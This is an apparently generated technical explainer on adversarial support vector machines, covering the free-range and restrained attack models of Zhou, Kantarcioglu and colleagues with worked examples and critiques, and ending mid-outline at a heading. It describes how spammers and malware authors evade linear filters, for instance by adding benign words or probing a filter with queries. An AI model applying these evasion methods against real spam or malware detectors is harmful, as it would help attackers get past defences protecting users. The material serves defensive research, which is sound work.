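# Adversarial support vector machines under free-range and restrained attack models

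## Support vector machines and attackers who change their data

A support vector machine (SVM) learns a rule from labelled examples and uses it to sort new cases into two classes. Engineers have built SVMs into spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion detectors. Attackers benefit when these systems misclassify a case, and they can often change the case to make that happen. For example, a spammer can rewrite a message, and an intruder can alter network traffic. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) proposed accounting for such changes when training the SVM. The paper defines two models of how far an attacker can shift the data and, for each, seeks the SVM that performs best against the worst shift the model allows.

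### The linear SVM

An SVM works on numbers, so the first step is to describe each case by a list of features. For an email these might be the counts of particular words. The list turns the case into a point x in a space with one dimension per feature. Malicious points (spam, intrusions) carry the label y = +1 and benign points (legitimate data) the label y = −1. A linear SVM gives each point a score,

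s(x) = w·x + b,

where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. A positive score flags the point as malicious. Features with positive weights push the score up, and features with negative weights pull it down. The points that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more; w sets its orientation and b its position.

Many boundaries may separate the same two groups of training points. The SVM chooses the one with the widest margin. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) defines the margin as the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. A wide margin generally means fewer errors on new data. The distance of a point x from the boundary is |s(x)|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't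 move the boundary, so one can fix the scale by giving the nearest points on the two sides scores of +1 and −1. Those points then lie at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so finding the widest margin means finding the smallest ‖w‖.

Real classes overlap, so the method also needs a price for points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. That price is the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y·s(x)).

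A malicious point with a score of 2 costs nothing. At a score of 0.4 it costs 0.6, although the SVM still flags it, and at −1 it costs 2. Training chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·s(xᵢ)).

The first term favours a wide margin, the second penalises violations of it, and the constant C sets the trade-off between them. The expression is convex, which means any local minimum is also a global minimum, so standard solvers can find the minimum reliably.

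A filter with a single feature shows how few training points determine the boundary. Suppose that the benign training points lie at 0 and 1, the malicious ones lie at 3 and 5, and C is large enough to keep every point out of the margin. The boundary then falls at 2, halfway between the nearest benign and malicious points, and the score is s(x) = x − 2. Moving the malicious point at 5 to 50 changes nothing, since its loss stays zero. Moving the one at 3 to 2.5 shifts the boundary to 1.75. Biggio and colleagues explain that, in general, w is a weighted sum of the training points in which every point beyond the margin has weight zero. Cortes and Vapnik called the points that determine the margin support vectors, and observed that they make up a small part of the training data.

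### Evasion

A support vector machine's boundary depends on where the borderline cases lie in its training data. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious point after training so that the classifier labels it benign.

Spammers, for example, can leave the sales pitch alone and append words that are typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek studied this attack in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters on roughly half a million emails that Hotmail users had labelled, set both to block 10% of legitimate mail by mistake, and estimated how many extra words would get half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them. The most frequent words of ordinary English worked, but the spammer needed at least 845 of them and usually well over a thousand. Fewer were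 needed when the words were common in ordinary English but rare in spam. With the best such word list, 112 were enough against one filter and 149 against the other. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter and see which ones it blocked needed only about 30.

Like a linear SVM, both filters add up one weight per feature and compare the sum with a threshold. If twenty harmless words each have a weight of −0.05, adding them all to a message lowers its score by 1 and leaves its sales pitch unchanged.

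Ordinary training assumes that the classifier will work on data from the same distribution as its training data. Biggio and colleagues call this assumption stationarity. The spammer has broken it, and the usual checks depend on it too. Cross-validation, in which one trains on part of the data and measures accuracy on the rest, reliably predicts later accuracy only if future data resemble past data, so a filter can score well and still fail within weeks of its release. Evasion differs from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that training produces a bad classifier.

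One response is to retrain the classifier whenever a new trick appears. Lowd and Meek had encouraging preliminary results with frequent retraining. But retraining is reactive, so some spam always gets through before the new examples arrive. The alternative is to guess the attacker's next move and train against it in advance.

### Training against the worst allowed move

Such a guess needs a precise form. An attack model states, for each malicious point x, the set A(x) of displacements δ that the learner assumes the adversary can apply, so that x may turn up at test time as x + δ. Given an attack model, the learner (whoever trains the classifier) replaces the hinge loss of each malicious point by the largest hinge loss that any allowed displacement could produce. The training problem becomes

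minimise over w and b:  ½‖w‖² + C [ Σ over malicious i of max over δᵢ in A(xᵢ) of max(0, 1 − s(xᵢ + δᵢ)) + Σ over benign i of max(0, 1 + s(xᵢ)) ].

This is min-max training, which can be read as a game with two moves. The learner commits to w and b, then the adversary sees them and picks the worst allowed displacement for every malicious point. Because the score is linear, s(x + δ) equals s(x) + w·δ, so the adversary's best choice is the allowed δ that minimizes w·δ. The game is zero-sum because the learner bears all of the loss the adversary adds.

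Sources differ on the order of moves. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, class the 2012 work as a simultaneous game, where neither side sees the other's choice. The formula better fits a game in which the learner moves first, because the maximum is inside the minimum, with w and b already fixed. That order also matches practice, since spammers can study a released filter by sending messages to it, as the same survey notes in a different context.

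The one-feature filter shows what the inner maximum does. Suppose the adversary can lower the feature of any malicious point by up to 1. In the worst case, the points at 3 and 5 move to 2 and 4, so the learner places the boundary at 1.5, halfway between 1 and 2, with the score 2x − 3. If a spammer then moves a new message from 2.8 to 1.8, the ordinary SVM scores it −0.2 and lets it pass, but the min-max SVM scores it 0.6 and blocks it. The min-max SVM also blocks a legitimate message at 1.6, with a score of 0.2, whether or not anybody is attacking. The ordinary SVM scores that message −0.4 and lets it pass.

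If the adversary can lower the feature by 2, the malicious point at 3 can land on top of the benign point at 1. No choice of w and b then brings the pair's combined loss below 2, because both points get the same score, and any score that suits one is wrong for the other. If the adversary has no limit and any feature has a nonzero weight, he can change that feature until the score is as low as he likes, so the worst-case loss is infinite. The learner can avoid this only by setting every weight to zero, which gives every point the same score b and therefore puts every message in the same class. *Adversarial Data Mining for Cyber Security*, by Kantarcioglu and Xi, states the general condition when presenting a related method for corrupted features: learning is possible only if the adversary's power has a reasonable bound. The kind of classifier learned therefore depends on which bound the attack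 model sets and how tight it is.

### What earlier work assumed the attacker knows

Two earlier papers had already treated classification as a contest, and they differ most in how much they let the attacker know.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave both sides complete information. Their classifier was naive Bayes, a standard spam filter of the time that adds up evidence word by word. The adversary knows the filter's parameters and incurs a cost for each feature he changes. He looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message through, and leaves the message alone if that cost exceeds the value of success. The classifier is designed with knowledge of the adversary's reasoning and adjusts for it. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that methods for data that drift over time do not solve this problem, because they do not let the change depend on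 the classifier.

In experiments by Dalvi and colleagues on a collection with 481 spam messages, the plain filter missed 94. After an adversary added at most 20 well-chosen words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. The classifier that anticipated the attack missed 93. This result is a best case, because the classifier faced exactly the adversary it was built for. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that in practice the two sides are unlikely to know each other's parameters.

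Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, rejected the assumption of perfect knowledge and asked what an attacker could find out. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and a cost function that measures how much worse a changed message serves the attacker's purpose. The attacker can also submit messages and see whether the filter blocks them. This is enough to attack a linear classifier with continuous features. The attacker alters the blocked message step by step until the filter passes it, which gives a message close to the decision boundary. Changing one feature of that message at a time, and measuring how far each must move before the filter's decision changes again, reveals the features' relative weights. The attacker then changes only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries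 stays manageable, growing polynomially with the size of the problem, and that the resulting message has a cost at most slightly above the minimum.

That result covers linear SVMs, so keeping w and b secret is weak protection wherever an attacker can run tests. However, Lowd and Meek assumed that the attacker knows which features the filter measures and can build messages with any feature values he wants. They called this assumption an idealisation, and Zhou and colleagues later objected to it for the same reason.

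### The aims and assumptions of the 2012 paper

Zhou and colleagues wanted a defence that relies less on such knowledge. They did not specify what the adversary knows about the classifier and assumed only that he loses something by changing malicious data. Their attack models do require little information, just the valid range of each feature or a rough idea of where benign data lie. But the min-max objective prepares the learner for the worst displacement, which depends on the weights w, so it implicitly assumes an adversary who acts as if he knew them. This is a sensible precaution for a linear classifier, given how much a few queries can reveal.

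The adversary in their paper can move only malicious points. A spammer, for example, can add innocent words to his own messages but can't change the messages other people write. This assumption is why the training problem above has an inner maximum for malicious points but not for benign ones. It also affects the geometry, since all the anticipated movement comes from one class. Zhou and colleagues note that one could relax the assumption for cases where the attacker also alters benign data.

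Zhou and colleagues also assume that an attacker wants to place his data where benign data are common, but that a point becomes less useful to him the further he moves it from its own class. In their example, a thief with a stolen credit card can avoid notice by keeping his purchases to amounts the card's owner might plausibly spend, but he then steals less. Dalvi and colleagues had included this trade-off in their game as an explicit penalty for each change. Zhou and colleagues instead let the attacker move a point anywhere within a set A(x) but not outside it. Their objective has no term for the usefulness lost by moving a point, so the model can account for that loss only through the shape and size of A(x).

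Researchers derived a support vector machine, which they named AD-SVM, for each of two attack models. The free-range attack lets a malicious point move anywhere within the valid feature values, up to a strength that the learner sets, while the restrained attack lets it move only part of the way toward benign data. The researchers measured each version's accuracy under simulated attacks milder and harsher than the one it assumed. They concluded that training against the free-range attack can make the classifier too pessimistic when real attacks are mild, and that the restrained version performs better across the range of attack strengths.

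## The free-range attack: movement anywhere in the feature box

The free-range attack is the looser of the two attack models that Zhou and colleagues built into AD-SVM. It starts from the feature box, the set of points whose every feature lies between a stated minimum and a stated maximum. For feature j, call these limits xmin_j and xmax_j. The adversary may shift feature j of a malicious point x by any amount δ_j that satisfies

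Cf·(xmin_j − x_j) ≤ δ_j ≤ Cf·(xmax_j − x_j).

The number Cf, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the attack. The adversary can move x_j by up to a fraction Cf of the distance to either end of the feature's range. Nothing moves at Cf = 0, and the point can go anywhere in the box at Cf = 1. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1 and a malicious point has the value 0.8. At Cf = 0.3 the adversary can lower it by up to 0.24 or raise it by up to 0.06, so it ends between 0.56 and 0.86. That interval is 0.3 wide, as it would be for any starting value in the range.

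The adversary needs to know only the range of each feature to make an allowed move. Choosing the most damaging move also requires knowing whether increasing each feature raises or lowers the score.

### Choosing the ends of each range

The learner has to supply the limits, which matter because every allowed displacement is a fraction of the distance to one of them. The smallest and largest values in the data are an obvious choice, but a few odd cases can then stretch the box. Zhou and colleagues used Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, in their experiments. One of its features counts the capital letters in an email. Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues (1999), in *SPAM E-mail Database*, give its range as 1 to 15,841, with a mean of 283 and a standard deviation of 606. At Cf = 0.1, an adversary with an average message could add about 1,556 capitals but remove only 28, because the most extreme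 email in the collection sets the upper limit.

To discard such extremes, Zhou and colleagues suggest setting the limits for a Gaussian feature at the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles, the values below which 1% and 99% of the data fall. They say this range covers most of the data points, which is true for a single feature, since only 2% of points fall outside. But a point lies in the box only if all its features are within their limits. If the features are independent, a box with d features contains 0.98 to the power d of the points, which is about 32% for the 57 features of Spambase. Real features are correlated and often far from Gaussian, so the true share would differ, but the box could easily leave out a large part of the data.

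The constraint can misrepresent the worst case for a malicious point outside the box. With the range 0 to 1 again, a point at 1.2 and Cf = 0.5, the constraint is −0.6 ≤ δ ≤ −0.1. This interval excludes zero, so the adversary has to lower the feature by at least 0.1. If the feature has a positive weight, this makes no difference, because he wants to lower it anyway. If the weight is negative, lowering the feature raises the score and makes the message look more malicious, so on that feature the learner prepares for an attack weaker than leaving the message unchanged.

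One simple fix is to set the lower limit to the smaller of Cf·(xmin_j − x_j) and zero, and the upper limit to the larger of Cf·(xmax_j − x_j) and zero. Another is to clip extreme values to the ends of the range beforehand. The published formula uses neither fix, and the derivations that follow assume that all training points lie inside the box.

### The worst case for a given classifier

Suppose the learner has fixed w and b. The displacement changes the score by the sum of w_j·δ_j over all features, and no feature's limits depend on another feature, so the adversary can minimise each term separately. He moves each feature as far as the constraint permits, lowering it if w_j is positive and raising it if w_j is negative.

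Let c be the corner of the box that has xmin_j for every feature with a positive weight and xmax_j for every feature with a negative one. (Where the weight is zero, either end will do.) The best displacement is then Cf·(c − x), which puts the attacked point at

x + δ = (1 − Cf)·x + Cf·c.

All malicious points therefore move in straight lines toward the same corner, and each covers the same fraction of its distance. Because the score is linear, the attacked score is

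s(x + δ) = (1 − Cf)·s(x) + Cf·s(c).

No point in the box scores lower than the corner c. The signs of the weights alone determine this corner, so a spammer who knows which words raise the score and which lower it can carry out the worst attack without knowing the size of any weight.

If s(c) is negative, a malicious point stays flagged only when its original score is greater than Cf/(1 − Cf) times |s(c)|. That multiple is 0.43 at Cf = 0.3, 1 at Cf = 0.5 and 9 at Cf = 0.9, so the required score grows much faster than Cf.

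Suppose a single feature runs from 0 to 1, with a benign point at 0.2 and a malicious point at 0.8. The weight is positive because the malicious point has the higher value, so the attack moves that point toward the corner at 0. The malicious point reaches 0.56 at Cf = 0.3 and 0.4 at Cf = 0.5, and a threshold can still separate it from the benign point. At Cf = 0.75 the two points coincide, and at higher strengths the malicious point is below the benign one. A negative weight would put the points in the wrong order even without an attack, so separation fails from Cf = 0.75 on. At Cf = 1 the malicious point ends at 0, where there may be no benign data.

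With a second feature, the adversary can raise one value while lowering the other. Let the first feature measure sales vocabulary and the second office vocabulary, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The benign point is at (0.2, 0.7), the malicious point is at (0.8, 0.3), and the classifier is s(x) = x₁ − x₂. The malicious point scores 0.5, the benign point −0.5 and the corner (0, 1) scores −1. At Cf = 0.3 the malicious point moves to (0.56, 0.51) and scores 0.05, so the classifier still flags it. At Cf = 0.5 it moves to (0.4, 0.65), scores −0.25 and is classified as benign.

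At Cf = 0.5, changing b would let the classifier separate the two points again, because the malicious score of −0.25 is still above the benign score of −0.5. At Cf = 2/3 the two scores are equal, and no value of b separates them with these weights. The learner can withstand stronger attacks by ignoring office vocabulary, the second feature. To match the benign point on that feature, the malicious point must rise by 0.4 out of a possible 0.7, which takes an attack strength of about 0.57. On sales vocabulary it must fall by 0.6 out of a possible 0.8, which takes a strength of 0.75. At strengths between 0.57 and 0.75, any weight on office vocabulary brings the attacked malicious score closer to the benign one, so min-max training on these two points sets that weight to zero.

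A feature therefore loses its usefulness sooner when the gap between the classes is small compared with the room the adversary has to move. A few extreme values make a feature more vulnerable because they widen that room. In Spambase, the word "george" is a sign of legitimate mail because the legitimate messages came from filed work and personal emails. According to Hopkins and colleagues, it makes up 0.77% of the words in an average email and 33.33% in the most extreme one. Even if no spam contained the word, the average for legitimate emails would be only about 1.27%. At Cf = 0.04, an adversary working with the recorded range can raise every spam message to at least 1.33%, which is above the legitimate average. The lowest nonzero strength that Zhou and colleagues tried was 0.1, more than twice as high.

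### Collapse at full strength

At Cf = 1 the attacked score of every malicious point is s(c), whatever the point looked like before. Training then yields a classifier that ignores its input. To prove this, take any w and b, write t for s(c), and suppose there are m malicious and n benign points. The malicious points together cost m·max(0, 1 − t). Each benign point scores at least t, since no point in the box scores lower than c, so each costs at least max(0, 1 + t). The total hinge loss is therefore at least

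m·max(0, 1 − t) + n·max(0, 1 + t).

If we replace w with zero and b with t, every point scores t, the loss equals this lower bound, and the margin term ½‖w‖² vanishes. The replacement is strictly better than any classifier with a nonzero weight, so the optimum has w = 0.

The learner can then choose only t. The loss is smallest at t = −1 if most points are benign, so the classifier labels everything benign, and at t = 1 if most are malicious, so it labels everything malicious. With equal numbers, every t from −1 to 1 gives the same loss. An adversary with no limits also forces every weight to zero, so confining a full-strength adversary to the feature box doesn't help the learner.

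Collapse can come well before Cf = 1, as it did at 0.75 in the one-feature example. For classes of equal size the threshold has an exact form. Let p be the mean of the malicious points and q the mean of the benign ones, with n points in each class. The attack moves the malicious mean to p′ = (1 − Cf)·p + Cf·c. The hinge loss of a point is never less than 1 − y·s, so adding up over all points gives a total loss of at least

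2n − n·w·(p′ − q).

If Cf is large enough for the attack to close the gap between the class means p and q on every feature, w·(p′ − q) cannot be positive for any w. The loss is then at least 2n, which w = 0 and b = 0 achieve. If the attack leaves a gap on some feature, a small weight on that feature lowers the loss in proportion to the weight, while the margin term grows only with its square, so some nonzero weight lowers the objective. Collapse therefore begins at the attack strength that closes the last of these gaps. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, several learners trained at Cf = 0.7 or 0.9 have the same accuracy at every attack strength, as a classifier that ignores its input would.

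### Separate budgets for separate features

A single Cf implies that the adversary can change every feature equally well. Zhou and colleagues point out that Cf can instead be a list of numbers, one per feature, because in many applications some features can change and others cannot. The adversary then moves feature j a fraction C_j of the way to its corner value, so he cannot change a feature whose C_j is 0.

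A feature with a budget of 1 gets zero weight, even if all the other budgets are small. For every malicious point, the adversary lowers the term w_j·x_j to its minimum over the feature's range, w_j·c_j. Setting w_j to zero and adding the original w_j·c_j to the constant b therefore leaves each malicious point's worst-case score unchanged. For each benign point, w_j·x_j was at least w_j·c_j, so neither its score nor its loss can rise. The margin term shrinks if w_j was not already zero, so a nonzero weight is never optimal.

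An adversary can often change a feature easily in only one direction. A spammer can add innocent words at will, but he loses part of his message if he removes sales words. To model this, the learner needs separate budgets for lowering and raising each feature, an extension of what Zhou and colleagues propose. Suppose the budget for lowering a feature is 0 and the budget for raising it is 1. If the feature's weight were negative, the adversary would raise the feature to xmax_j in every malicious point. The learner could then make the same replacement as before, setting the weight to zero and adding w_j·xmax_j to b, without increasing any worst-case loss. The learner therefore needs no negative weight on such a feature. A positive weight can still be useful, because raising the feature then only makes the message more suspicious.

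A filter might count the word "meeting", up to 10 times, and give it a weight of −0.2. A spam message without the word scores 1.5. A legitimate message that contains it four times scores −0.3, but would score 0.5 without it. The filter sorts both correctly until the spammer adds "meeting" ten times, which lowers the spam's score to −0.5. Setting the weight to zero and lowering b by 1 gives the spam a score of 0.5 and the legitimate message −0.5, however many times either contains the word. But the filter can then no longer use the word as evidence, so it may block a legitimate message that depended on the word to get through.

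Malware researchers have reached similar rules by hand. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, sorted the features of Windows programs by the direction in which an attacker could easily change them. They dropped features that an attacker could set to any value, which corresponds to giving them zero weight. They kept imported library functions, which are easy to add and hard to remove, in a classifier whose score never falls when more of them appear. A digital signature from a trusted company is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so it can safely count as evidence that a program is benign. The resulting classifier caught 62% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, roughly 13% less than an ordinary classifier that used all the features.

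Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, attribute the loss in such detectors to benign features no longer being able to count as evidence. Their own detector for Android malware takes the largest value across an app's features instead of adding them up as a linear model would, and combines these values so that adding features to an app can never lower its final score. None of the attacks in their tests evaded it, and Herzog and colleagues report that it is about as accurate as the best ordinary detectors.

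These guarantees hold only if the features can move in just one direction. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, proved that a detector is robust if attackers can only raise its features and raising them never lowers its score. They warn that proportions do not meet the first condition, because adding other content lowers them. Spambase records each word's frequency as a percentage of all the words in an email. If "free" appears four times in a 100-word spam message, its share is 4%, and adding 100 harmless words cuts that to 2%. In the web spam data, the other real data set that Zhou and colleagues used, each example is a list of counts rescaled to unit length, so adding one kind of content shrinks the values of all the others. On either data set, a learner that assumed spammers could not lower the features would be wrong.

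### The claim to cover every attack

Zhou and colleagues describe the free-range model as general enough "to cover all possible attack scenarios as far as data modification is concerned", a claim Kantarcioglu and Xi repeat in *Adversarial Data Mining*. It is true at Cf = 1 in the sense that the adversary can move any malicious point anywhere in the box. But at that strength the learner can do nothing except give every case the same label.

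When Cf is below 1, the model leaves out some ordinary attacks. Deleting a word moves its count to the bottom of the range, which needs a budget of 1. At Cf = 0.5 the spammer can only halve the count. If features are either present or absent, any budget under 1 produces only intermediate values that no real message has. The learner may still gain some protection by preparing for partial moves on every feature at once, even though the model excludes the attack the spammer would actually carry out.

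Other changes fall outside the box, as when a future message has a feature value higher than any in the training data. A change may also not register as movement at all, because an attacker can use material that the classifier doesn't measure. Herzog and colleagues found that, in one large collection of Android apps, 85% of the distinct feature strings in the test period had never occurred in the training year. A detector with a fixed list of features cannot register any of these new strings.

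The box also contains points that no real object could produce. SCI2S's *Spambase data set* lists the highest recorded share of each word: 33.33% for "george", 20.83% for "hp", 16.66% for "hpl", 14.28% for "lab" and 22.05% for "edu". If all five had negative weights, the worst corner would be an email in which these words made up 107% of the text. The box allows this because it limits each feature separately. Preparing for impossible emails still protects the filter against real ones, but it lowers accuracy on legitimate mail for no benefit.

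Even a possible set of feature values may be useless to the attacker. Kantarcioglu and Xi give the example of an intruder who steals data slowly to escape notice. Cutting the download speed to zero would hide him perfectly but defeat the purpose of breaking in. If zero is the bottom of the range, the free-range model at Cf = 1 allows that choice like any other. For a similar reason, Herzog and colleagues call an attack on feature values alone a theoretical upper bound, since the values may not correspond to a working app. They say an attack must use available changes, preserve what the program does, look plausible and survive the detector's preprocessing, none of which the free-range constraint requires.

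Some evidence suggests that training against a more realistic set of attacks gives a better defence. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues trained neural networks to detect malicious PDF files, then tested them with altered files. Ordinary training stopped 11.1% of the attacks, training against changes of equal size in all features stopped 87.4%, and training against changes that followed the correlations among benign files stopped 92.9%. Accuracy on unaltered files was 99.5%, 97.6% and 97.8% respectively. Most of the protection came from training against attacks at all, but the more realistic changes added 5.5 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered files compared with equal-size changes. The figures don't carry over directly to a linear SVM and a feature box, because these were neural networks facing a limit on the total size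 of a change.

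## The restrained attack: movement part of the way toward benign data

Zhou and colleagues designed the restrained attack to account for what an attacker loses by changing his data, which the free-range model leaves out. The adversary chooses a target, a point where he expects benign data to be common, and moves each feature of a malicious point part of the way toward it. The more the malicious point and the target differ in a feature, the smaller the fraction of that difference he may cover, because a large change is more likely to spoil the attack. Kantarcioglu and Xi call the same model the "targeted attack", a term other security researchers use for an attack on one particular case.

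### Choosing the target

Ideally, the adversary would pick a separate target for every malicious point, weighing what he loses by changing the point against what he gains. Zhou and colleagues point out that this takes a great deal of knowledge about the features and sometimes about the classifier, and they suggest three easier choices. The adversary can use the centroid of the benign data, which requires only a rough average of each feature. He can use a single benign point he has observed, such as a legitimate email from his own inbox. Or he can generate an artificial point from an estimate of the benign distribution, which requires some idea of how much the features vary and which ones vary together.

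To train against the attack, the learner must also choose a target. Zhou and colleagues used the centroid in their experiments. They report that random benign points gave similar results, but they do not show those results.

The centroid of a set of benign emails contains a small amount of every word that occurs in any of them. If the emails fall into two groups, such as work and personal mail, the centroid may lie between the groups, where there are no emails. Spam that reaches the centroid may therefore resemble no benign email. This matters less with a linear classifier, because the centroid's score is the average score of the benign emails, so the spam gets that score too.

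Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2019), in *Support vector machines resilient against training data integrity attacks*, based a poisoning attack on the restrained model. They too used the centroid, and assumed that the attacker knows the distribution of normal data. They concede that this exaggerates the attacker's abilities, but argue that he could often approximate the distribution. For example, someone who sells data through a crowdsourcing marketplace could study the samples of honest suppliers. A spammer could approximate it even more easily, since he receives legitimate mail.

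### The share of the gap

Let xt_j be the target's value for feature j. Zhou and colleagues place two conditions on the displacement δ_j of a malicious point x:

|δ_j| ≤ |xt_j − x_j|

0 ≤ (xt_j − x_j)·δ_j ≤ Cξ·(1 − Cδ·|xt_j − x_j| / (|x_j| + |xt_j|))·(xt_j − x_j)².

The left half of the second condition fixes the direction. The product of the gap and the displacement cannot be negative, so the feature moves toward the target or stays put. Dividing the right half by the squared gap gives the largest share of the gap that the feature may cover:

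r_j = Cξ·(1 − Cδ·|xt_j − x_j| / (|x_j| + |xt_j|)).

Both constants and the relative gap, |xt_j − x_j| / (|x_j| + |xt_j|), lie between 0 and 1. The share r_j therefore never exceeds 1, and the first condition is redundant as long as the point and the target differ. If they are equal, the second condition holds for every δ_j, and only the first stops the feature from moving without limit. The training problem that Zhou and colleagues print omits the first condition, and this defect affects the learner.

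In the one-feature example, suppose the malicious point is at 0.8 and its target is the benign point at 0.2. The gap is 0.6, and because the two values add up to 1, the relative gap is also 0.6. With Cξ = 1 and Cδ = 1, the attacker can move the point up to 40% of the way to the target, to 0.56, which is where the free-range attack moved it at Cf = 0.3. With Cξ still at 1, the attacker can move it up to 70% of the way, to 0.38, at Cδ = 0.5, and all the way to the target at Cδ = 0.

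Zhou and colleagues write that the displacement gets smaller as the point and the target get further apart. The share of the gap that the point may cover does shrink, but the distance it may move can grow. With the target at 0.2 and both constants at 1, a point at 0.4 may cover two thirds of its gap, or about 0.13, while a point at 0.8 may cover only 40% of its gap, or 0.24.

### Why there are two constants

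Cδ alone works when the classes are far apart. When they are close together, the relative gap is small, so Cδ does little to limit movement. A malicious point at 0.5 with a target at 0.4 has a relative gap of about 0.11, so even at Cδ = 1 it can move up to 89% of the way to the target. Zhou and colleagues considered this too aggressive for data near the boundary, where a slight change is enough to cross it.

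Zhou and colleagues mention the option of letting Cδ exceed 1, but this can make the constraint impossible to satisfy for features with a large relative gap. At Cδ = 1.5, for example, a relative gap of 1 gives a share of −0.5, and no displacement satisfies the constraint, not even zero. They instead added Cξ, which scales down every share by the same factor. The table gives the furthest position each of the two points can reach.

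| Cδ | Cξ | From 0.8 toward 0.2 | From 0.5 toward 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.411 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.406 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.728 | 0.473 |

Zhou and colleagues advise setting one constant and fixing the other at 1. With Cξ fixed at 1, lowering Cδ from 1 to 0 raises the share of the gap the attacker can cover from 1 minus the relative gap to 1. With Cδ fixed at 1, lowering Cξ from 1 to 0 reduces that share from 1 minus the relative gap to 0. For the point at 0.8, the learner therefore has to lower Cδ to model an attacker who covers more than 40% of the gap, and Cξ to model one who covers less.

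A larger Cδ holds the attacker closer to his original data, so he loses less malicious utility and his attack is weaker. Zhou and colleagues introduce Cδ as a constant "modeling the loss of malicious utility", which is easy to misread because it suggests that a larger value means a larger loss. Their name for Cξ, a "discount factor", is also awkward, because the attack is strongest at Cξ = 1, where there is no discount.

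### The worst displacement for a given classifier

Suppose that the learner has fixed w and b. As in the free-range model, the adversary can treat each feature separately. If moving toward the target lowers the score, he moves the full share r_j. If it raises the score or leaves it unchanged, he has no reason to move. The lowest score he can reach is

s(x) − Σ_j r_j·max(0, w_j·(x_j − xt_j)).

In the earlier two-feature example, the malicious point had 0.8 for sales vocabulary and 0.3 for office vocabulary, the benign point had 0.2 and 0.7, and the score was the first value minus the second. Moving either feature toward the benign point lowers the score. With both constants at 1, the adversary may cover 40% of the gap in sales vocabulary and 60% of the gap in office vocabulary. This moves the point to (0.56, 0.54), where its score is 0.02 and the classifier still flags it. Lowering Cδ to 0.5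 lets the adversary move the point to (0.38, 0.62), where its score is −0.24 and the classifier no longer flags it.

Suppose the filter also measures links and gives them a positive weight because spam usually has more of them. One spam message has a link value of 0.1, while the benign centroid has 0.3. Removing links would lower the message's score but move it away from the target, and adding links would raise the score. The adversary therefore leaves the feature at 0.1. In the free-range model, he could lower it.

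If the same adversary can move his other features all the way to the target, his message has the centroid's vocabulary but fewer links, and it scores lower than the centroid. The worst case therefore need not lie on the straight line from the point to its target, but it always lies in a smaller box with the point and the target at opposite corners.

To find this worst case, the adversary has to know which weights are positive and which are negative, but he can do reasonably well without that knowledge. If he moves every feature the same share r of the way to the target, the score changes by r·(s(xt) − s(x)), so it falls whenever the target scores lower than his original message, as a typical legitimate email usually does.

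### Dependence on where zero lies

The relative gap depends on the ratio between two values, so it stays the same if a purchase is measured in cents instead of dollars, but changes if the same number is added to every value. The consequences described here are deduced from the formula, and Zhou and colleagues discuss only one case. They observe that a feature cannot move at Cδ = 1 if the point and the target lie on opposite sides of zero, and they offer this as an example of values that are far apart. However, the relative gap is 1 for any pair with opposite signs, even values as close as 0.001 and −0.001.

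Subtracting 0.5 from every value in the one-feature example puts the malicious point at 0.3 and the target at −0.3. At Cδ = 1, the point can no longer move at all, whereas before it covered 40% of the gap. At Cδ = 0.5, it covers half the gap instead of 70%, stopping at the equivalent of 0.5 on the original scale instead of 0.38. Adding 10 to every value has the reverse effect: the relative gap falls to about 0.03, and the point covers 97% of the distance even at Cδ = 1.

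The limit on an attacker's movement can depend on an arbitrary choice of where a feature's zero lies. For example, a thief might plan a card purchase for 2 p.m. when the cardholder usually shops at 10 a.m. If the bank counts hours from midnight, the values are 14 and 10, and at Cδ = 1 and Cξ = 1 the thief can move the purchase as early as 10:40 a.m. If the bank counts from noon, the values are 2 and −2, and the thief can't change the time at all.

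Shifting the data does not change an ordinary linear SVM's classifications, because the constant b adjusts to offset the shift. It does not affect the free-range model either, since the ends of each range shift along with the data. In the restrained model, however, the shift changes the attacker that the learner trains against.

Engineers often centre their data before training an SVM by subtracting each feature's average over all training points. The malicious and benign averages then have opposite signs on every feature where they differ, because the overall average is now zero. If the target is the benign centroid and Cδ = 1, a malicious point can change a feature only if its value is already on the benign side of the overall average, so the points that most need disguising on that feature cannot change it.

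Synthetic data can have the same problem without any centring. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham (2012), in *Sparse Bayesian Adversarial Learning Using Relevance Vector Machine Ensembles*, tested a different defence on two classes with means at (−5, −6) and (5, 6). The spread within each class is small enough that nearly every point has the same sign as its class mean in both features. A restrained adversary who aimed at the benign centroid with Cδ = 1 could move almost none of them. The problem does not affect the results for that defence, which did not use the restrained model, but it is relevant to the AD-SVM experiments that fix Cδ at 1.

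Weerasinghe and colleagues avoid this weakness because their attacker moves every feature by the same share of its gap, wherever zero lies. The restrained model would cap every feature's movement at the same share of its gap if the learner set Cδ to 0 and varied Cξ, but the advice to keep one constant at 1 rules this out. A learner who still wants larger gaps to have smaller shares could divide the gap by the width of the feature's range instead of by |x_j| + |xt_j|. In the one-feature example, where the range runs from 0 to 1, this gives the same relative gap of 0.6, and shifting the data would no longer change it.

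### Missing words
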